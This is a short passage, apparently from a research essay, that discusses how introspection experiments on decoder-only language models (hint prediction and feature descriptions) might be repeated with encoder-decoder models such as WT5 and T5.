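The hint experiment would be the easiest to repeat with an encoder-decoder, since it requires only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers could run WT5 with and without many inserted words and train a copy to predict the effects. To show that it has access to its own workings, the copy would have to predict them better than a different model with the same training. Feature descriptions would be harder to transfer. Li and colleagues insert the vector at the start of the copy's single network, which works partly because all layers of a decoder-only model add to one running vector. In T5, an encoder vector would have to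 pass through the encoder again and then through cross-attention to reach the decoder, and nobody seems to have tested whether the decoder could then describe it.
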